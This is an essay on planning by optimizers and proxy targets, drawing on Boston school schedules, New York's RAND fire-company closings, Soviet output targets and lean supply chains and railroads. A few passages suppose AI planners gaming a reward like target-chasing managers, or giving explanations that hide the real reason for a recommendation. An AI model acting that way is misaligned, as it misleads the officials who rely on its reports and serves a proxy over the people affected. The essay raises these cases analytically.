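Defenders of a single objective reply that every choice implies a rate of exchange between values, even if no one states it. A city that pays $25 million to route a project around a neighborhood has treated the neighborhood's continuity as worth at least that much. If it refuses to pay $10 million to avoid a similar neighborhood across town, the residents there deserve an explanation. Stating the rate makes such inconsistencies visible.

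Boston shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. The plan would have changed the times of about 106 schools and saved $12 million a year, or roughly $113,000 per changed school. By rejecting it, the city acted as if avoiding the disruption was worth at least that much per school, plus whatever the extra sleep was worth. This estimate is useful, but it is an average that counts a 15-minute shift the same as a two-hour one. It also doesn't show that anyone held this valuation, since officials may have just given way to the pressure.

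The modelers' figures did make the trade-offs easier to challenge. The new schedule lasted about two weeks, compared with 27 years for the old one. But The Regulatory Review notes that the consultation hadn't made clear how far start times would move, and that families couldn't try out the model. Families could therefore challenge the weights only after they saw the results.

Another reply is that surveys can estimate what people value. Boston ran one, and the modelers found broad disagreement even within single schools. Each extra point of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Schools with more disadvantaged students also had lower response rates, so a planner that used the answers as weights would have given those families too little influence.

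Surveys that ask for prices also have problems. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People seemed to be expressing concern about birds in general, so dividing their answers by the number of birds would produce a meaningless price per bird.

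Offering money can also change the value a survey is meant to measure. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. About 51% said yes, but support fell to about 25% when the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation. A planner that treated consent as something to buy would have predicted that support would rise.

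With a protected minimum, planners don't have to weigh a value against others inside the model. During the Boston dispute, city council president Michelle Wu argued that no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. The program could easily have included that limit. A school moving from 9:30 to 7:15 would then have needed three years. This would have delayed some of the savings and some of the extra sleep, but nobody would have had to specify that tradeoff in advance.

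Firm limits work well when there are only a few, such as a ban on construction on a sacred stretch of river. They can handle consent too, if the rule is that the utility builds only where the community has agreed and the community itself supplies the answer. They work less well when there are many. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe helping San Francisco draw zones within which families could choose a school. No map satisfied all of the district's ideal constraints. Larger zones generally produced more diverse schools and smaller ones kept children closer to home, so people had to weigh these values against each other to decide which limits to loosen.

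### Whether language models change this

A language model, unlike a mathematical optimizer, can consider reasons expressed in words. Given Boston's plan and a few hundred letters from parents, it could probably have warned officials before the vote that early school finishes would be a problem for parents with fixed work shifts. It could also question how the district had defined the problem, which an optimizer can't do.

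Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues use language models in a more limited way. They found that people often can't say how strict a constraint should be until they see what it does to the map, so their process alternates between asking people what they want and generating maps. They built an interactive tool with language models to help connect the two steps. This is close to the process of argument that Rittel and Webber wanted, but each preference still has to become a constraint before the optimizer can use it.

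Other systems summarize what the public says. In 2025 the British government reported that Consult, its language-model tool, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results close to those of human officials. That would save a lot of work on a large infrastructure consultation. But counting themes again reduces values to numbers. If 900 people complain about construction noise and three mention a burial ground, the burial ground will look trivial.

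Language models can also help people find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write group statements from the opinions of British participants and revise them in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. However, the groups discussed public policy questions and did not have to decide which of them would live near a new substation.

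A language-model planner that recommends one route over another still makes a trade-off, and its explanation may not give the real reason for the choice. Officials could check whether the recommendation changes when 300 families would lose their homes instead of three, just as they could vary the transformer's chance of failure.

Written comments also leave out the views of residents who don't submit any. A language model could interview residents cheaply in many languages, which might bring in some of the families who didn't answer Boston's survey. It could also simulate the missing residents at almost no cost, but simulated residents can't consent to anything.

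## Evidence from New York fire companies and Soviet output targets

Governments allocated scarce equipment with models and numerical targets long before AI planners existed. People disagree about whether the human planners favored what they could count and, if so, whether to blame the measure, the calculation or the people in charge. In New York in the 1970s, analysts helped the fire department decide which fire companies to close, and critics have blamed the analysts ever since for the burning of the South Bronx. Soviet planners gave factories output targets in tonnes and units for about sixty years, while repairs and spare parts suffered.

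### A fire department short of fire companies

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources barely grew. Some companies (crews with an engine or a ladder truck) went out more than 8,000 times a year, nearly once an hour. In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration and the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had grown out of military research, founded the New York City-RAND Institute to work on the city's problems. Green and Kolesar (2004) recount the history of its fire project, which Kolesar worked on, in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*. The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up five years of alarm records that nobody had analyzed before.

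Adding companies had disappointed the department. In July 1967 it put a new company, Engine 85, in the same firehouse as Engine 82, expecting to halve Engine 82's workload. But in 1968 Engine 82 was still the busiest company in the city, and Engine 85 was the second busiest. Alarms had risen, but a RAND report quoted in Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood* also blamed a dispatching rule. Dispatchers had to send three engines and two ladder trucks to every alarm if they were available. At busy times they often weren't, so only one of each went. Engine 85 filled the gap, mostly by going to trash fires and false alarms as a second or third engine that wasn't needed.

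The analysts proposed sending fewer companies at first to alarms that were probably minor, a policy called adaptive response. In this case, better calculation increased slack by leaving more engines in their firehouses, ready for the next fire.

### Why response time stood in for lives

Experimenting on the real city could have killed people, so the team built a computer simulation that represented each firehouse, company and fire by a set of attributes. The analysts could move a firehouse or change a dispatching rule, run the simulation again and compare the response times.

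They knew response time was a substitute for what the city wanted. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed both the use of such proxies and the problem that loss of life is important but rare. In 1970, New York's worst year of the period for fire deaths, 310 people died in 245 fires, or about one fire in every 500. The effect of moving one company would take many years to show up in the number of deaths, if it ever did, whereas every trip by a fire engine produces a response time.

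In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012), the team presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". RAND tried to measure part of the effect in *Fire Severity and Response Distance*, which reported that 3–7% of fires were already serious when companies were dispatched, meaning that they had destroyed more than 15% of a building's contents. In wooden and other non-fireproof buildings, the share that was serious on arrival typically rose by about 5% for each extra mile the company had to travel. If this means 5% of the share rather than five percentage points, as the report's other comparisons suggest, an extra mile would raise it from, say, 5% to 5.25%. Longer response times went with more damage, as the team had presumed, but response time was a weak predictor of damage.

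### The square-root law

Kolesar spent days in a room covered with maps of firehouses and fires, wondering whether a simple law explained them. Edward Blum, who led the project, immediately answered that response distance falls with the square root of the number of companies, because "Distance is the square root of area".

If n available companies share a region of area A, each covers an area of A/n. The width of that patch grows with the square root of its area, so the average distance D to a fire is:

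D = k√(A/n)

The constant k depends on the street pattern and where the firehouses are. Quadrupling the number of companies halves the response distance. *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances* (Kolesar and Blum, 1973) confirmed the relationship with theory, simulations and real measurements.

Suppose two districts each cover 16 square miles and k is 0.6. The first has 16 available companies, so the average distance is 0.6 miles. The second has four, so the average is 1.2 miles. Closing a company lengthens the average trip by 3% in the first district and by 15% in the second. A planner who wants the least harmful closing will therefore tend to look where companies are dense.

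The effect on time can be smaller still. Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines traveled, so the team timed them, despite objections from the firefighters' union. On short trips an engine is still accelerating, so its travel time grows only with the square root of the distance. If every trip in the dense district were that short, closing one company would add 1.6% to the average travel time. According to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, ISO, which rates American fire departments, still uses RAND's travel-time equation.

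However, n is only the number of companies free to respond. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) accounted for this by including the alarm rate and the time each alarm takes. On a summer evening in the Bronx, about half the companies were typically out. If eight of the dense district's 16 companies are busy, closing one leaves seven free instead of eight, because the fires still need the same work. The average distance then rises by 7%, more than twice the increase in a quiet hour. The firehouse-siting model of 1975, the simplest and most influential of RAND's fire models, computed static response times, which do not account for companies being out on calls. That simplification makes closings look least harmful in the busiest districts.

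### Equal times or shorter trips

The square-root law doesn't determine where companies should go. That depends on the objective. Suppose the two districts share 20 companies, and one has eight times as many fires as the other:

| Aim | Companies in busy district | Companies in quiet district | Average distance to a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 10 | 10 | 0.76 miles |
| Shortest average trip | 16 | 4 | 0.67 miles |
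| Companies in proportion to fires | 18 | 2 | 0.69 miles |

An optimizer that gives every fire equal weight puts most of the companies in the busy district, but engines then have to travel twice as far to reach people in the quiet one. Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, built a model with one adjustable number that let fire chiefs choose a balance between equal response times across districts and the shortest average response time.

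Thomson explains how a focus on response times can take fire companies away from the neighborhoods with the most fires. When the city has money, it opens companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there. When money runs short, those fast times make the same neighborhoods look overprotected. Thomson used records of more than 21,000 serious fires from 2002 to 2010 to examine 26 companies that the city closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011. Of these, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

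Some of that may have come from misuse of the model. When Green and Kolesar visited the department in the early 2000s, nobody running the siting model had a background in operations research. The program could no longer weight response times by the number of fires, and no one understood the old code well enough to fix it, so staff made rough adjustments by hand. In the example above, dropping the weights changes the best division from 16 and 4 to 10 and 10. Ackoff warned that optimal plans go out of date, and this case suggests that the programs used to produce them can too.

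### What the city closed, and who decided

The first closings came in November 1972, when alarms had fallen slightly and pressure on the budget was growing. Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1975) report in *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* that the department disbanded six of its 375 companies, permanently moved seven others and introduced adaptive response in areas with many fires. They put the savings at over $5 million a year, a little more than 1% of the operating budget.

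By 1974 the city was in a severe financial crisis, and the mayor's office explicitly asked for more closings. The analysts used their models to find the closings that would lengthen response times least. By 1978 the department had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Green and Kolesar acknowledge that other considerations, "some overtly political", influenced the choices. Larson (2002) recalls in *Public Sector Operations Research* that the new mayor shut down the institute in 1975, during the crisis.

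The models therefore had more influence on where the cuts fell than on how large they were. Some of the most drastic measures had little to do with response times. In July 1975 the city laid off 1,600 firefighters and closed 21 companies, then reopened all 21 within about two weeks as money arrived. That year it also cut engine crews from five people to four and ladder crews from six to five. Four firefighters arrive as quickly as five, so a planner judging by response time would not see any loss.

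Politics also determined which advice the city ignored. The analysts pointed out that the city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although fires peaked in the evening. They devised several staffing plans to fix this, but the firefighters' union defeated all of them.

Much of the anger was about "second sections", extra companies that shared a firehouse with an overworked one, the first of which was Engine 85. Wallace and Wallace (2017) write in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* that union pressure and arbitration led to 16 companies opening in poor neighborhoods in 1968, most of them second sections. Wolfe counts 12 second sections and finds that the department disbanded or moved ten of them in 1972 and 1974. So bargaining had added spare capacity where the fires were, and the analysts later helped the department remove much of it.

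Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010) blames the fire chief, John O'Hagan. In New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, the argument is summarized as follows: O'Hagan used RAND's analysis to justify closing companies in the Bronx while whole neighborhoods burned. Wolfe, a member of O'Hagan's family, replies that Flood cites no internal document showing how the department made its decisions, and that RAND was not present when it made them. Wolfe also points out that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost only five between 1965 and 1977, but those totals include the expansion of the late 1960s, so they are weak evidence about the cuts.

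### The Wallaces' charges and the modelers' reply

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who study cities and public health, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and became the project's most persistent critics. Thomson quotes their four main charges:

- The team judged plans by calculated travel time instead of by records of deaths, injuries, damage and workload.
- It tested its formulas only against its own simulation.
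- The resulting cuts made firefighting worse by almost every measure.
- The decline set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighborhood to the next.

The first criticism is largely fair, although the team had a good reason for its choice because deaths were rare. The second is overstated, because the team also timed real fire engines. But those tests could show only whether the formulas predicted travel time, not whether travel time predicted deaths.

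The fourth charge, if true, is the most damaging to the models. The siting model took the number of fires from past records and treated it as fixed. But if slow responses let buildings burn out, and the empty shells attract more fires after the tenants leave, then closing a company raises that number. A planner could minimize response times perfectly and still miss most of the harm.

The two sides argued in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. In *Rand-HUD Fire Models*, the Wallaces questioned the competence and professional responsibility of the RAND team and of the whole field. Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1980), in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, answered that the Wallaces had been repeating these allegations for more than three years and that the article they were supposedly criticizing barely mentioned New York.

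Wolfe cites the exchange for evidence that the death rate did not rise. Civilian deaths per structural fire averaged 0.0054 from 1972 to 1978, compared with 0.0061 from 1958 to 1971. The Wallaces had projected 340 deaths for 1976, but the city recorded 289. These figures are evidence against the claim that each fire became deadlier, but they don't rule out the claim that the cuts caused more fires, because deaths would then rise along with fires and the ratio could stay the same.

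### What caused the fires

According to the Wallaces, the spread of fires accelerated in 1968, while the city was still opening companies, so something other than the closings must have started it, though the closings may have made it worse. Department figures collected by Wolfe show that structural fires in the Bronx rose from 10,937 in 1969 to 13,996 in 1976. They then fell to 10,054 in 1978, when many of the closed companies had still not reopened. By then the department had rehired most of the laid-off firefighters, and fewer buildings were left to burn.

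The historian Bench Ansfield offers a different explanation in *Born in Flames* (2025). In an interview with Temple University (2025), Ansfield argued that the fires were lit "for profit", mostly by landlords who wanted insurance money. Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book, describes a government-backed insurance program that let landlords insure buildings for far more than they were worth. One landlord bought a building for $5,000, insured it for at least 50 times as much and hired a handyman to burn it with 17 families inside. (The handyman botched the job.)

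The best evidence for this explanation is that fires barely touched public housing in the Bronx or the buildings that the city took over from landlords who had stopped paying taxes. These buildings depended on the same fire companies as their neighbors. Public housing towers are more fire-resistant than old tenements, which might explain part of the difference, but many of the repossessed buildings were old tenements too. The country also lost tens of thousands of apartment buildings to fires, according to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, and fire company closings in New York can't explain the fires in other cities.

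Landlord arson and fire service cuts could both have contributed, though. A landlord can start a fire that spreads to the building next door because the fire crew is late or too small. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar neighborhoods that differed only in whether they lost a company. But many of the companies the city closed were in places where fires were already increasing, and those places would probably have had more fires anyway. The models probably made it easier to take companies from neighborhoods that needed them. The number of homes lost as a result is unknown, and may be a very small share of the roughly 100,000 lost in the Bronx between 1970 and 1981.

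*Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation* (Kolesar, 2012), the published version of a later lecture, examines which technical and nontechnical factors gave the project such a high impact. Green and Kolesar had already named several, including a stable team that worked on the same problems for six years and a fire chief who saw the analysts as allies. These are useful lessons about getting a model adopted. But adoption is much easier to establish than an effect on deaths, so even a history of the project can end up using adoption as a proxy for that effect.

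The project did leave the city better prepared for one disaster. On September 11, 2001, more than 200 companies, about half the city's total, went to the World Trade Center. Chiefs used a relocation program designed by Kolesar and Warren Walker to help decide where to move several dozen other companies, and the rest of the city kept adequate protection. The program's objective included coverage for fires that might start next, so it protected resilience even on a day unlike any in its records.

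### Soviet factories and their targets

Soviet planners used cruder measures than New York did, and much less optimization. Gosplan, the state planning committee, drew up yearly plans, which ministries turned into targets for each factory in tonnes, meters, units or total value. Managers earned bonuses for meeting these targets. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because their output was measured in tonnes. The economist Alec Nove collected many similar cases, such as transport targets in tonne-kilometers that rewarded long detours. These are standard examples of what economists later called Goodhart's law.

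Tractor factories neglected spare parts because they could meet a target for weight or value more easily with whole tractors than with thousands of small, fiddly components. Farms stripped some machines to keep others running, and factories made their own parts in small workshops at high cost. Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), described how they put off repairs and rushed production at the end of each period to meet the plan. The next target was usually based on the last result, so managers also had a reason to hide how much their factories could produce.

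Much of this evidence comes from emigrants, official complaints and satirical magazines, all of which overrepresent the worst cases. A comparison of military and civilian goods is more informative. Soviet factories that made military goods also had output targets, but military buyers kept their own inspectors there with the power to reject bad work, and the quality of military goods was generally better.

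### Kornai's account of shortage

The Hungarian economist János Kornai thought bad targets were only part of the problem. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he argued that socialist firms had a "soft budget constraint". A firm that lost money could expect the state to rescue it, so cost did little to limit how much steel, labor or machinery it asked for. Demand was almost unlimited, so supply could never catch up.

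Shortages then made themselves worse, because managers who couldn't count on next month's delivery ordered extra this month, which lengthened the queue for everyone else. Soviet-style economies therefore had plenty of slack, but much of it was in the wrong place. One factory might have a warehouse full of bearings while another stood idle because it lacked one. A planner who counted only total stocks would have wrongly thought the system was well protected.

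Kornai's *Rush versus Harmonic Growth* (1972) had also described how leaders in a hurry to industrialize postponed housing, services and upkeep. That was a political choice about priorities, which they carried out through output targets. Hungary provides a partial test, because it abolished compulsory output targets for most firms in 1968. Shortages eased but did not disappear, as one would expect if the targets were a cause but not the main one.

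### Kantorovich's proposed cure

Decades earlier, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had proposed a more precise remedy. In the late 1930s, a plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of wood among its machines to get the most output. His solution, published in 1939, was an early form of linear programming. It gave each scarce resource a multiplier, now called a shadow price. Kantorovich came to believe that such prices could guide the whole economy.

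Suppose a factory has 1,000 tonnes of steel and farms have 1,000 broken tractors. A new tractor takes 4 tonnes of steel, and a kit of spare parts to repair a broken one takes 0.2 tonnes. If the plan rewards new tractors, the factory makes 250 of them and no kits.

If the planner instead maximizes the number of working tractors added, the factory makes 1,000 kits with the first 200 tonnes and 200 new tractors with the rest, adding 1,200 in total. One more tonne of steel would then add a quarter of a tractor, so steel's shadow price is 0.25 tractors per tonne. At this price, the steel in a repair kit is worth 0.05 of a tractor, and the kit puts one tractor back to work. A manager who earned credit at these prices would make the spare parts first, even without an order from Moscow.

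Soviet planners made little use of the idea for the economy as a whole. Kantorovich, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975, finished a book about it in 1942 but couldn't publish it until 1959. Official doctrine held that value came from labor, so a price for the scarcity of steel or land looked like capitalist economics. The prices would also have taken decisions away from ministries. Calculating them required far more computing power than the country had, and honest data on what each factory could do, which managers had good reason to hide. Planners used mathematical methods more for narrower problems, such as routing freight and planning the growth of single industries, as Michael Ellman described in *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973).

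Even with honest data and fast computers, whether the remedy worked would have depended on the planner's objective. A planner that maximized the number of new tractors would give repair kits no value, even if its shadow prices were accurate.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The Soviet record is weak evidence about the dangers of powerful optimizers, although it is often cited as a warning about them. Planners in Moscow mostly balanced supplies against needs and added a few percent to last year's figures, while factory managers exploited the targets to earn bonuses. A mathematical solver earns no bonus and conceals no information, so it is more like Kantorovich's method than like those managers. A reinforcement-learning system is closer to the managers, because its training rewards whatever raises the score. Either kind of planner would still get much of its data from people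 who may gain by distorting it.

New York is a closer match, since the analysts there did optimize under scarcity and did use a proxy. They worked slowly, though, on a few closings at a time, and the chiefs, unions and courts could all object. But when unions and neighborhoods sued to stop the closings, the strength of the analysis helped the city win. An AI planner might carry more authority in such disputes than a RAND report did, and it would work faster, leaving less time to object.

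An AI planner would also have better information. RAND's analysts started with punch cards in terrible condition, while a modern planner could link each fire to the building, the crew and the damage, and estimate losses directly. It would then have less need to use response time as a substitute for losses, though deaths would still be too rare to show the effect of most single closings. The fire department had much better records in 2011 than in 1972, but average response time was still one of its main criteria for choosing which companies to close.

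## Evidence from lean supply chains and railways

Manufacturers and railroads have spent decades cutting slack, as New York did when it closed fire companies. Critics say these cuts improve quarterly results but cause losses that appear only in a shock. Defenders reply that most idle stock is waste, and that a lean company can handle a shock well if it knows its weak points. Most of the evidence comes from decisions people made, though AI inventory systems now make some of the same decisions.

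### Stock as waste and as a buffer

In just-in-time production, parts arrive in small, frequent deliveries shortly before the factory needs them. The opposite approach, "just in case", relies on extra stock, backup suppliers and spare capacity. Toyota developed just-in-time production, and American companies copied it in the 1980s and 1990s, when managers came to see inventories as a possible sign of inefficiency, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

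A standard formula for order sizes shows where the savings come from. Suppose a factory uses 10,000 valves a year, each order costs $800 in paperwork and freight, and storing a valve costs $4 a year. The cheapest order size is √(2 × 10,000 × 800 / 4), or 2,000 valves. Average stock is half an order, or about five weeks' supply. If a closer relationship with the supplier cuts the cost of an order to $8, the cheapest order size falls to 200 valves and average stock falls to less than four days' supply. The yearly cost of ordering and storage falls from $8,000 to $800.

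The factory in this example held five weeks of stock only because orders were expensive, but the stock also happened to protect it against a fire at the supplier's plant. Nobody chose to give up that protection, and the formula doesn't account for the likelihood of a fire.

It also leaves out a benefit of low stock. If the supplier drills the valves wrongly, a factory that orders 2,000 at a time may own 2,000 bad valves before anyone fits one to a car. With small deliveries, workers find the fault within days.

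### Ortiz's estimates

*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2022) estimates both the benefits and the risks of just-in-time production. Ortiz, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, searched news reports and company filings for phrases such as "just-in-time" and "zero inventory", and identified about 200 adopters among roughly 5,000 American manufacturers between 1980 and 2018. After adoption, a firm's inventory fell by about 13% relative to its sales, and its sales rose by 9%. Adopters also grew more steadily from year to year, but their growth followed the national economy 25–30% more closely than other firms' did, and severe local weather cut their sales by about 3% more.

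These are correlations, and firms that are already productive may be more likely to adopt just-in-time production. Ortiz therefore built a model in which firms decide how much stock to hold and whether to pay the setup costs of just-in-time. Ortiz fitted the model to the data and compared it with the same economy without just-in-time. Firms in the lean economy were worth 1.3% more. Ortiz then simulated an unexpected supply shock in both economies, large enough to reproduce the 3.4% fall in US output between 2019 and 2020.

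Output in the lean economy fell by about 3.4% instead of 3.0%. That contraction was "roughly 15%" deeper according to the paper's abstract and 13% deeper according to its body. Lean firms ran out of materials more often, and those that still had materials used them sparingly.

The revised version, Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, changed both the comparison and the shock:

| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
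|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Economy without just-in-time | Economy fitted to 1971–89 |
| Gain to firms in normal times | Value up 1.3% | Profits up 8.8% |
| Gain in welfare | 1.4% | 0.38% |
| Extra fall in output in the shock | 0.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Extra output lost | About $100 billion | Just over $300 billion |

The new shock is mainly a jump in the cost of placing an order, which is especially hard on firms that order often. When Ortiz added a fall in suppliers' productivity, the gap narrowed to about 1 point. So the direction of the result is fairly stable, but its size depends heavily on the type of shock. Ortiz's Federal Reserve Board staff page, updated in February 2026, lists the 2022 discussion paper but no journal version.

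Other models partly support this. In *The Aggregate Effects of Global and Local Supply Chain Disruptions* (2023), Alessandria, Khan and colleagues found that shipping delays do more damage when inventories are already low. Aubhik Khan and Julia Thomas had earlier found that inventories make almost no difference to ordinary business cycles. Both findings could be right, because inventories may matter little in a mild recession but a lot when ports close.

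The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes lean methods, doubts that low inventories caused the pandemic's shortages. It points out that US businesses' ratio of inventory to sales had been rising since 2010 and was back at its 2000 level. It blames long supply chains, which have moved much of the stock onto container ships. This is a reasonable objection to blaming just-in-time for everything, but a factory that has run out of parts has little use for stock on a delayed ship.

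### Why the gain and the loss can't simply be netted

Comparing the 1.3% gain with the 15% loss requires a common unit and an estimate of how often shocks occur. The gain is a share of firms' value, while the loss is a share of a contraction that may come once in several decades. The two figures alone therefore don't show that lean production is a disaster.

Ortiz made such a comparison in the 2022 version, in terms of welfare. Just-in-time production left people better off even with a shock like the pandemic. The shock to suppliers' productivity would have to be almost 14%, about ten times the simulated one, to reverse this result.

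By a rougher calculation from the 2023 figures, a lean economy that gains 0.38% a year and loses an extra 1.7% of a year's output in a shock makes up the loss in about four and a half years, or nine if a slow recovery doubles the loss. This wrongly treats output and welfare as the same thing, but shocks as bad as the pandemic seem to be much rarer than one every nine years.

However, an average doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. Shareholders get much of the extra profit, while workers who lose their jobs and customers who can't get supplies bear much of the loss. The firms in Ortiz's model also ignore the possibility of a huge shock when they choose how much inventory to hold. And the estimates describe manufacturing in general, where most customers can wait a month for a new car, but a hospital can't wait that long for electricity.

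### Sensible firms in a fragile network

Even firms that prepare for disruptions can end up in a fragile network. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, modeled firms that each need several custom parts from suppliers that also need custom parts, and so on down the chain. In the model, a firm can operate only if at least one supplier of each part is working and delivers.

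Suppose every firm needs two parts and has two possible suppliers for each, and each supply relationship works 90% of the time. At the first tier, where suppliers themselves have no such needs, both suppliers of a part fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Both parts therefore arrive 98% of the time (0.99²). At the next tier, a supplier has to be working, which has a 98% chance, and also has to deliver. In the formula that Elliott and colleagues give, if a firm's suppliers each work with probability r and deliver with probability x, the firm works with probability:

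(1 − (1 − xr)²)²

Applying this repeatedly gives the share of firms that work at each depth:

| Tiers of custom parts | Relationships work 90% of the time | 85% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10 | 97% | 87% | 42% |
| 15 | 97% | 87% | Less than 0.1% |

A drop from 90% to 85% does limited damage, but a further drop to 80% destroys the deep chains. For very deep chains the threshold is just over 84%, which Elliott and colleagues call a "precipice". A manager who looked only at direct suppliers would see a fall from 96% to 92% and have little reason to panic.

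Firms can pay to make their supply relationships more reliable, but they spend less than would be best for everyone because part of the benefit goes to customers further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues proved that, over a range of costs and profits, firms' own choices leave the network on the verge of collapse. It can absorb the failure of individual suppliers, but a small shock to every relationship at once brings it down. A planner acting for the whole network would never choose that position, because a slight increase in reliability at that point brings a very large benefit.

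This is an argument for giving an AI planner a view of the whole chain, since separate planners for each firm would have the same incentives as the firms do now. But this is a highly simplified model, in which failures are independent apart from the general shock. The worst collapses also require many tiers of parts that can't be bought off the shelf, and there is no precipice if each firm needs only one such part.

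Stock can also cut a long chain into short ones. In the model, a firm that doesn't depend on custom deliveries always works, and Elliott and colleagues mention inventories as one way to avoid that dependence. If every fifth tier of the 15-tier chain held enough stock to keep working, 74% of the firms at the end of the chain would work at 80% reliability, instead of almost none. A few well-placed stockpiles could protect a chain that is lean everywhere else.

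### Toyota's three shocks

Toyota learned where to put its stockpiles partly through failures. Early on February 1, 1997, a fire at an Aisin Seiki plant destroyed the lines that made a small brake valve used in nearly every Toyota. Aisin was the only supplier. Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) report in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* that there were two or three days' worth of valves in stock, and that almost every Toyota plant had closed by Tuesday, February 4.

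Aisin sent its design drawings to other companies, and about 70 firms, including a maker of sewing machines, began producing valves on general-purpose machines. Assembly plants began to reopen after two days of near-total shutdown, and production was roughly back to normal nine days after the fire. Toyota lost output of about 70,000 vehicles but said it later made up most of them with overtime. Nishiguchi and Beaudet thought losses of 20 to 30 billion yen were unavoidable.

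In hindsight, a larger stock of valves would have been worth its cost. Aisin made 32,500 valves a day at roughly 1,000 yen each, so ten extra days of stock would have tied up 325 million yen. If holding stock costs 10% of its value a year, the extra valves would have cost about 33 million yen a year. That is worth paying to avoid a loss of 25 billion yen, even if such a fire happens only once in 700 years.

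But nobody knew in advance that the fire would hit the valves, and a car has over 30,000 parts. If Toyota spent 1 million yen per car on parts and built 15,500 cars a day, holding ten days' stock of every part would cost about 15.5 billion yen a year. The stock would pay for itself only if Toyota had a loss like this one about every 19 months. None of the companies that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed planned to abandon just-in-time production.

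Nishiguchi and Beaudet go further and credit just-in-time with the recovery. When stock is low, small problems stop the line, so Toyota's suppliers had years of practice in solving them quickly and together. The shutdown also gave them a strong reason to help, since most were losing money every day. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews at the companies involved, a few weeks after the successful recovery. A company with weaker ties to its suppliers might keep equally little stock and have no suppliers willing to help in a crisis.

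When an earthquake and tsunami hit northeastern Japan in March 2011, skill and cooperation were not enough for Toyota to recover quickly. It took half a year, partly because the chipmaker Renesas lost its main plant for three months (Davis, 2021, *How Toyota Dodged The Chip Shortage*). Other firms can machine a valve within days, but they can't quickly build a chip factory.

Toyota then built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reported that the database cut the time to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Shirouzu reported in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* that the company also told suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long an order took to arrive. Toyota's finance chief gave a lower figure of one to four months of stock for various components, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

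The chip shortage had led General Motors to cut production by 278,000 vehicles by May 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that Toyota kept its US lines running at close to 90% of capacity through June and outsold GM in the United States that year. Toyota's chip stockpile delayed the effects of the shortage, but the company still cut its planned worldwide production for September 2021 by about 40%.

It also protected only the parts on the list. On February 10, 2021, Toyota said it expected no trouble from the chip shortage. Three days later an earthquake disrupted other suppliers, and the company partially halted 14 production lines for two to four days each.

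Toyota's record is good evidence that a company can be lean and fairly resilient if it maps its risks and makes a few expensive exceptions, but it is weaker evidence that other companies can do the same. *What are the right configurations of just-in-time and just-in-case* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2024) surveyed Chinese manufacturers about the pandemic and found that extra stock and backup suppliers helped more as shocks got larger. But under large shocks, adding these measures improved performance only at firms that made little use of just-in-time. Most of the surveyed firms had apparently not found a way to combine just-in-time with extra stock and backup suppliers.

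### American railroads and the operating ratio

Freight railroads in the United States adopted lean operations in pursuit of a single financial target. Hunter Harrison, a railroad executive, developed the method, called precision scheduled railroading, in the 1990s and brought it to CSX in 2017. Railroads that use it move freight cars on fixed schedules through fewer sorting yards, in fewer and longer trains, with fewer locomotives and staff. By 2019 every large US freight railroad except BNSF had adopted some version.

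Investors judged the results largely by the operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by revenue, so lower is better. CSX's ratio fell from about 69% in 2016 to 58% in 2019.

This target can reduce throughput as well as resilience. Suppose a railroad earns $100 million and spends $60 million, for an operating ratio of 60%. New traffic that brings in $10 million and costs $8 million would add $2 million in profit, but it would raise the ratio to 68/110, or 61.8%. Managers judged on the ratio have a reason to turn that traffic away. An AI planner given the same target could refuse profitable freight as well as cut spare crews.

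The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2022 that the seven largest freight railroads had cut their combined workforce by about 28% between 2011 and 2021. Coal traffic shrank over the same period, so some of those jobs would have been lost anyway. In a 2019 report, the GAO found that average train length at two large railroads had grown by about a quarter since 2008, to 1.2 miles at one and 1.4 miles at the other.

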